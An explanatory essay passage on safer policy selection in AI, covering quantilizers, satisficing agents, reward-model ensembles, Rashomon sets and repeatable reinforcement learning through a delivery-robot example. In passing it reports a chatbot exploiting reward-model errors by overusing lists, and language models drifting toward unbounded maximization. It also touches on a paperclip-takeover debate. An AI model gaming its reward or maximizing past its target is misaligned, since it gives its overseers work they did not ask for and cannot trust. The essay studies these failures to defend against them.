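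Teney and colleagues conclude that the ordinary test score can't be used to identify the model that will work on unfamiliar data without further assumptions. In photographs, birds often appear in front of trees, so a classifier can score well by recognizing either. A bird classifier should rely on shape, but colour may be a sensible cue for traffic signs. The designer has to supply that knowledge, for example through a stress test with photographs of birds in city streets.

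Setting a minimum for one objective need not greatly reduce performance on another. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) steers a language model's answers as it produces them, maximizing helpfulness while keeping harmlessness above a threshold. On one safety dataset, it beat the best earlier multi-objective method by 22.3% in how often GPT-4 rated its answers at least as helpful, while still meeting the threshold. However, the threshold covers only harms that the harmlessness score detects.

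As in the search for fairer models, a test that a designer has used to choose a policy is no longer an independent check. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, and 100 of them are careful everywhere. Each of the other 900 misbehaves in half of all situations, with a different half for each policy. All 100 careful policies and about 28 careless ones (900/2⁵) would pass a stress test with five situations. Repeating the test wouldn't distinguish these 128 policies, because they all have perfect scores, but about 22% of them are careless. If careless policies also tend to look more human, the most human-like of the 128 is probably careless. Testing them in five new situations would expose all but about one of the 28 careless policies.

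A test intended as a final check can accidentally become a selection test. If a designer rejects each policy that fails and tries the next most human-like one until something passes, a careless policy will pass about once in 32 attempts. The designer therefore needs to hold back some situations until the choice is final, and needs new ones if the chosen policy fails.

### Choose at random, or quantilize

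Tests cover only the harms someone thought of. To limit other harms, a designer can optimize less. For example, picking at random, with equal probability, among the robot's three passing routes flattens two beds on average instead of five. But this average depends on how the designer lists the candidates. If the list contains nine slight variants of route 3, the average rises to more than four.

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, proposed the *quantilizer*, which starts from a trusted distribution, such as how often careful couriers take each route, instead of a list. The quantilizer ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from it. Taylor ranked options by expected utility, but the method works with any score, including a secondary objective for options within the slack.

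The guarantee takes three steps to derive:

1. Let γ(a) be the probability of option a under the trusted distribution, and h(a) the harm it does, which is never negative.
2. The quantilizer drops the lowest-ranked part of the distribution and scales up the rest by 1/q. No option's probability therefore exceeds γ(a)/q.
3. The expected harm is then at most Σ h(a)γ(a)/q, which is **1/q times the expected harm under the trusted distribution**.

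The argument holds for any h, including harms nobody has measured. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that picking from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much harm as following the trusted distribution, and picking from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

Suppose careful couriers take route 1 on 70% of days, route 2 on 25% and route 3 on 5%. They flatten half a bed a day on average. The table shows what happens when the robot quantilizes by human-likeness.

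| q | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Human-likeness | Beds flattened | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.51 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0.68 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

At q = 0.05, the robot behaves just like one that maximizes human-likeness, and the guarantee is too loose to matter.

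No other rule with the same guarantee scores higher than the quantilizer. The guarantee fails if a rule gives any option a probability above γ(a)/q, because all the harm might lie in that option. Within that limit, a rule scores highest by giving the top-scoring options as much probability as allowed, which is what the quantilizer does. *When to use quantilization* points out that subtracting a penalty for unusual actions from the score gives no such guarantee, because the agent still tends to settle on one action, which may be the harmful one.

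The same essay explains when quantilizing is worthwhile. If hidden harm can only be small, the designer may as well maximize. If all the common options score about the same, it is better to copy the couriers, since departing from them gains little. Quantilizing is best when some fairly common options score much better than average and hidden effects can be very bad but not very good.

That last condition matters because good and bad effects can cancel out in the trusted distribution. Suppose a tenth of ordinary actions each do 100 units of unnoticed harm and another tenth each do 100 units of unnoticed good. Ordinary behaviour then does no net harm, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might sample only from the harmful tenth and do 100 units of harm every time.

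The trusted distribution can cause other problems too. If the couriers flatten three beds a day, the limit at q = 0.1 is thirty a day. A distribution learned from the couriers may also include things they never do. The imitator described earlier gave reversing into a driveway a probability of 1%, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could reverse into driveways every time if that scored best.

Repeated choices can also weaken the guarantee. If harm adds up from day to day, the total is still at most 1/q times the couriers' total. But suppose a hedge dies only if the robot cuts through it ten days in a row. With q = 0.5, the robot can be twice as likely as the couriers to cut through on any one day, and so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely to kill the hedge. Quantilizing once over whole ten-day plans would keep the factor at 2.

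Support for quantilizers is therefore mainly mathematical. *When to use quantilization* left it to experiments to find out whether realistic tasks meet the conditions.

### Aim for a level instead of a maximum

A designer can also give an agent a level to reach, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) let the user specify a set of acceptable totals, such as ten apples or oranges in any mix for at most €1 each. Their planner calculates which totals the agent can still reach from each situation. At each step the agent chooses an action, possibly at random, and sets new targets for the situations that may follow, so that the average total stays within the original set.

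Many actions usually keep the target achievable, so the designer can favour cautious ones. The method needs an exact model of a finite world in which the agent never returns to an earlier situation. It also guarantees the target only on average, so an agent told to "buy ten pieces of fruit" could buy none half the time and twenty the other half. A delivery robot could likewise meet a human-likeness target of 0.6 by taking route 2 every day, which flattens one bed a day, or by alternating between routes 1 and 3, which flattens 2.5 on average. An added criterion favouring predictable behaviour would select route 2.

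Other methods learn by trial and error. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a rule that scores each action by subtracting the target from its average result, then multiplying by the share of past trials in which the agent took it. The agent takes the action with the highest score. Suppose it has taken action A 80 times with an average result of 5, and action B 20 times with an average of 4. With a target of 3, A scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and B scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the agent stays with A. With a target of 6, A scores −0.8 and B scores −0.4, so the agent switches to B, which it has tried less often.

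Under this rule, an agent therefore stops exploring once it finds a good enough policy, but it never stops if the target is too high. If the robot had to reach a human-likeness of 0.95 with a slack of 1, no route would qualify, and the robot would keep trying new routes through people's gardens.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) extends the idea to neural networks and recommends it for tasks like power control, where the priority is to keep supply above a threshold. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* reports promising early results on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown payoffs.

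A commenter on *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, which proposes this kind of agent, objected that the real problem is a capable agent with the wrong goals, whether or not it maximizes them. The commenter argued that a world that is 10% paperclips and otherwise full of things nobody cares about is no better than one that is all paperclips. The agenda's author agreed that avoiding maximization isn't enough, but replied that people might survive if an agent turned only 10% of the world into paperclips. Another worry is that an agent with a modest target may go to extremes to be certain of reaching it. To prevent this, the author suggests specifying a probability of success well below 100%.

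A system told to aim for a target level may not do so. *BioBlue* (2025) tested language models on tasks with bounded targets. Over long interactions, particularly with several objectives, the models drifted towards maximizing a single measure without limit.

### Keep several solutions

A designer can keep several near-optimal policies instead of committing to one, and let the system act only when they agree. If two of three robot policies would go round a garden and one would cut across it, the robot can stop and ask a person. This takes more time and computation, and it fails if all three policies learned from couriers who cut across.

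Combining reward models has the same limit, because it doesn't remove errors that all the models share. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, averaging five reward models reduced the errors that the chatbot exploited, but the chatbot still overused lists. Suppose each of five reward models overrates a different bad answer by 5 points. Averaging the scores cuts each error to 1 point, and using the lowest score removes it. But if all five models overrate lists by 2 points, the average and the lowest score are also 2 points too high. Models pretrained with different seeds agree less than models that share a pretraining seed, so a group of them should catch more errors.

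A designer can also use one solution and keep the others in reserve. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (ICML 2026) studies this as a defence against people who alter a model's inputs to make it err. The researchers used TreeFARMS to list near-optimal decision trees, found all the permitted input changes that made the best tree wrong, and tested the other trees on the altered inputs. Trees whose predictions on unaltered inputs differed more from the best tree's tended to be more accurate on the altered ones.

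Switching to a reserve tree helps only if the trees disagree, because two models' error rates can differ by no more than the share of cases on which they disagree. If an attack makes the best tree wrong on 60% of cases, a reserve tree that disagrees with it on 10% of all cases is still wrong on at least 50%. An attacker who has seen several trees might try to fool them all at once, but the researchers found that switching could still work against such attacks.

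The drawback is that a varied set of models reveals more about the training data. One small tree reveals little because it has few leaves to store information in. In the privacy experiment, the researchers trained trees on 100 records, then used a program to try to reconstruct the records from as many as 200 of the trees. The reconstructions were more accurate when the released trees differed widely than when they resembled the best one. Small neural networks showed a similar trade-off between robustness and privacy.

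With only 100 records, each record affects the trees a lot, so the leak may be smaller for a large dataset. The paper also proves that if K of n records change, every model in the old near-optimal set is in the new one once the slack grows by 2K/n, which is 2 percentage points for 10 changes in 1,000 records. Publishing the set for a large dataset therefore reveals little about whether any one person's record was in the data, although it can still reveal the data's general pattern.

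This stability also makes it practical to keep models in reserve. When the researchers changed 6% of the records and widened the slack accordingly, more than 80% of the models still qualified, so a firm doesn't need to search again after every small change. But the models remain good only relative to the new best one, and all of them may have become less accurate.

Switching works only after someone notices a problem. If residents complain about the robot, its designer can switch it from route 3 to route 1 the same day without retraining, but the robot flattens five beds a day until they complain.

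### Make the choice repeatable

Retraining can replace a policy that people have tested with one that scores equally well but behaves differently. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to make separate training runs produce similar policies by adjusting the *temperature*, a number α that controls how random a policy is. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the return the agent expects from that action.

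Suppose one run values left at 10 and right at 9, and another values left at 9 and right at 10. With α = 0.1, the first run almost always goes left and the second almost always goes right. With α = 10, the first goes left 52.5% of the time and the second 47.5%. Hussing and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the two policies is at most 2κ if α is at least the runs' largest disagreement about any action's value, divided by κ.

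A run has no access to what other runs have learned, so each one trains two value networks and uses the difference between their estimates as a substitute for comparing itself with other runs. The temperature is high while the estimates differ and falls as they converge. Keeping it high throughout also made policies similar, but the average return was about 7% lower than with the adaptive method at the same level of similarity.

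In tests on 18 simulated movement tasks with ten seeds each, this method reduced the divergence between runs about a hundredfold, with no loss of return when the settings were chosen well. At the strictest settings, one algorithm lost about 5% of its return and the other more than 10%. Extra randomness alone could explain a lower divergence, but the actions that policies took over 100 steps were also closer. In a running task, ordinary training produced one policy that began with a small hop, one that walked and one that built up to a larger jump. With the new method, all three began with a wide jump.

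*List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead guarantees that the final policy almost always comes from a short list that depends only on the task. Its planner puts the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one whose estimated value is within a tolerance of the best. It draws the tolerance at random, so an action is unlikely to fall so close to the limit that small estimation errors decide whether it qualifies. The list's length is proportional to states² × actions × steps², a product that equals 10,000 for a task with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps. Such a task has about 10³⁰ possible policies.

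The fixed order acts as a secondary objective, even if nobody intends it to. If "cut across the garden" comes before "go round" in the list of actions, the robot will cut across whenever both are near-optimal. A designer who uses this method should put the most cautious actions first.

A repeatable method can therefore repeat a bad choice, such as returning route 3 and flattening five beds after every retraining. A designer who compares ten identical policies also won't notice that training left the choice of route open. But a designer who finds the flattened beds once and fixes the cause can expect the fix to survive retraining. Hussing and colleagues don't settle when to preserve variety between runs, so it seems safest to look at varied solutions first and make the choice repeatable after testing them.

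### Record how the choice was made

Other people can judge a choice only if they know what the designer chose from. A useful record includes the slack and the measure it applies to, the number of candidates tried, their scores, the tests used for selection, the tests held out, and the reason for the final choice. If the designer used a stopping rule like the one for fairness searches, the record should also include the rule's threshold.

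Interpreting a passed safety test requires knowing how many candidates were tested. Suppose a harmful policy has a 5% chance of passing. If a designer tests 60 such policies, and their chances of passing are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. A report that mentions only the policy that passed would not show whether the designer tested one policy or 60.

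A record can leave out earlier attempts, so it helps to write down the slack and the selection rule before training and to log every run automatically. The double-edged Rashomon study argues that regulators and auditors should examine the whole set of near-optimal models a firm has produced. Handing over many varied models can expose the training data, so a firm may prefer to share each candidate's scores and let auditors request further tests.

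For the delivery robot, the record might include the slack of 1, the four routes tried, the three within the slack, and the choice of route 3 for its human-likeness of 0.9. It wouldn't include flattened flower beds, because nobody counted them. But a reviewer who saw the flattened beds could send the robot down the other two routes within the slack, count the beds it flattened on each, and find that route 1 would have spared them all and earned more reward.
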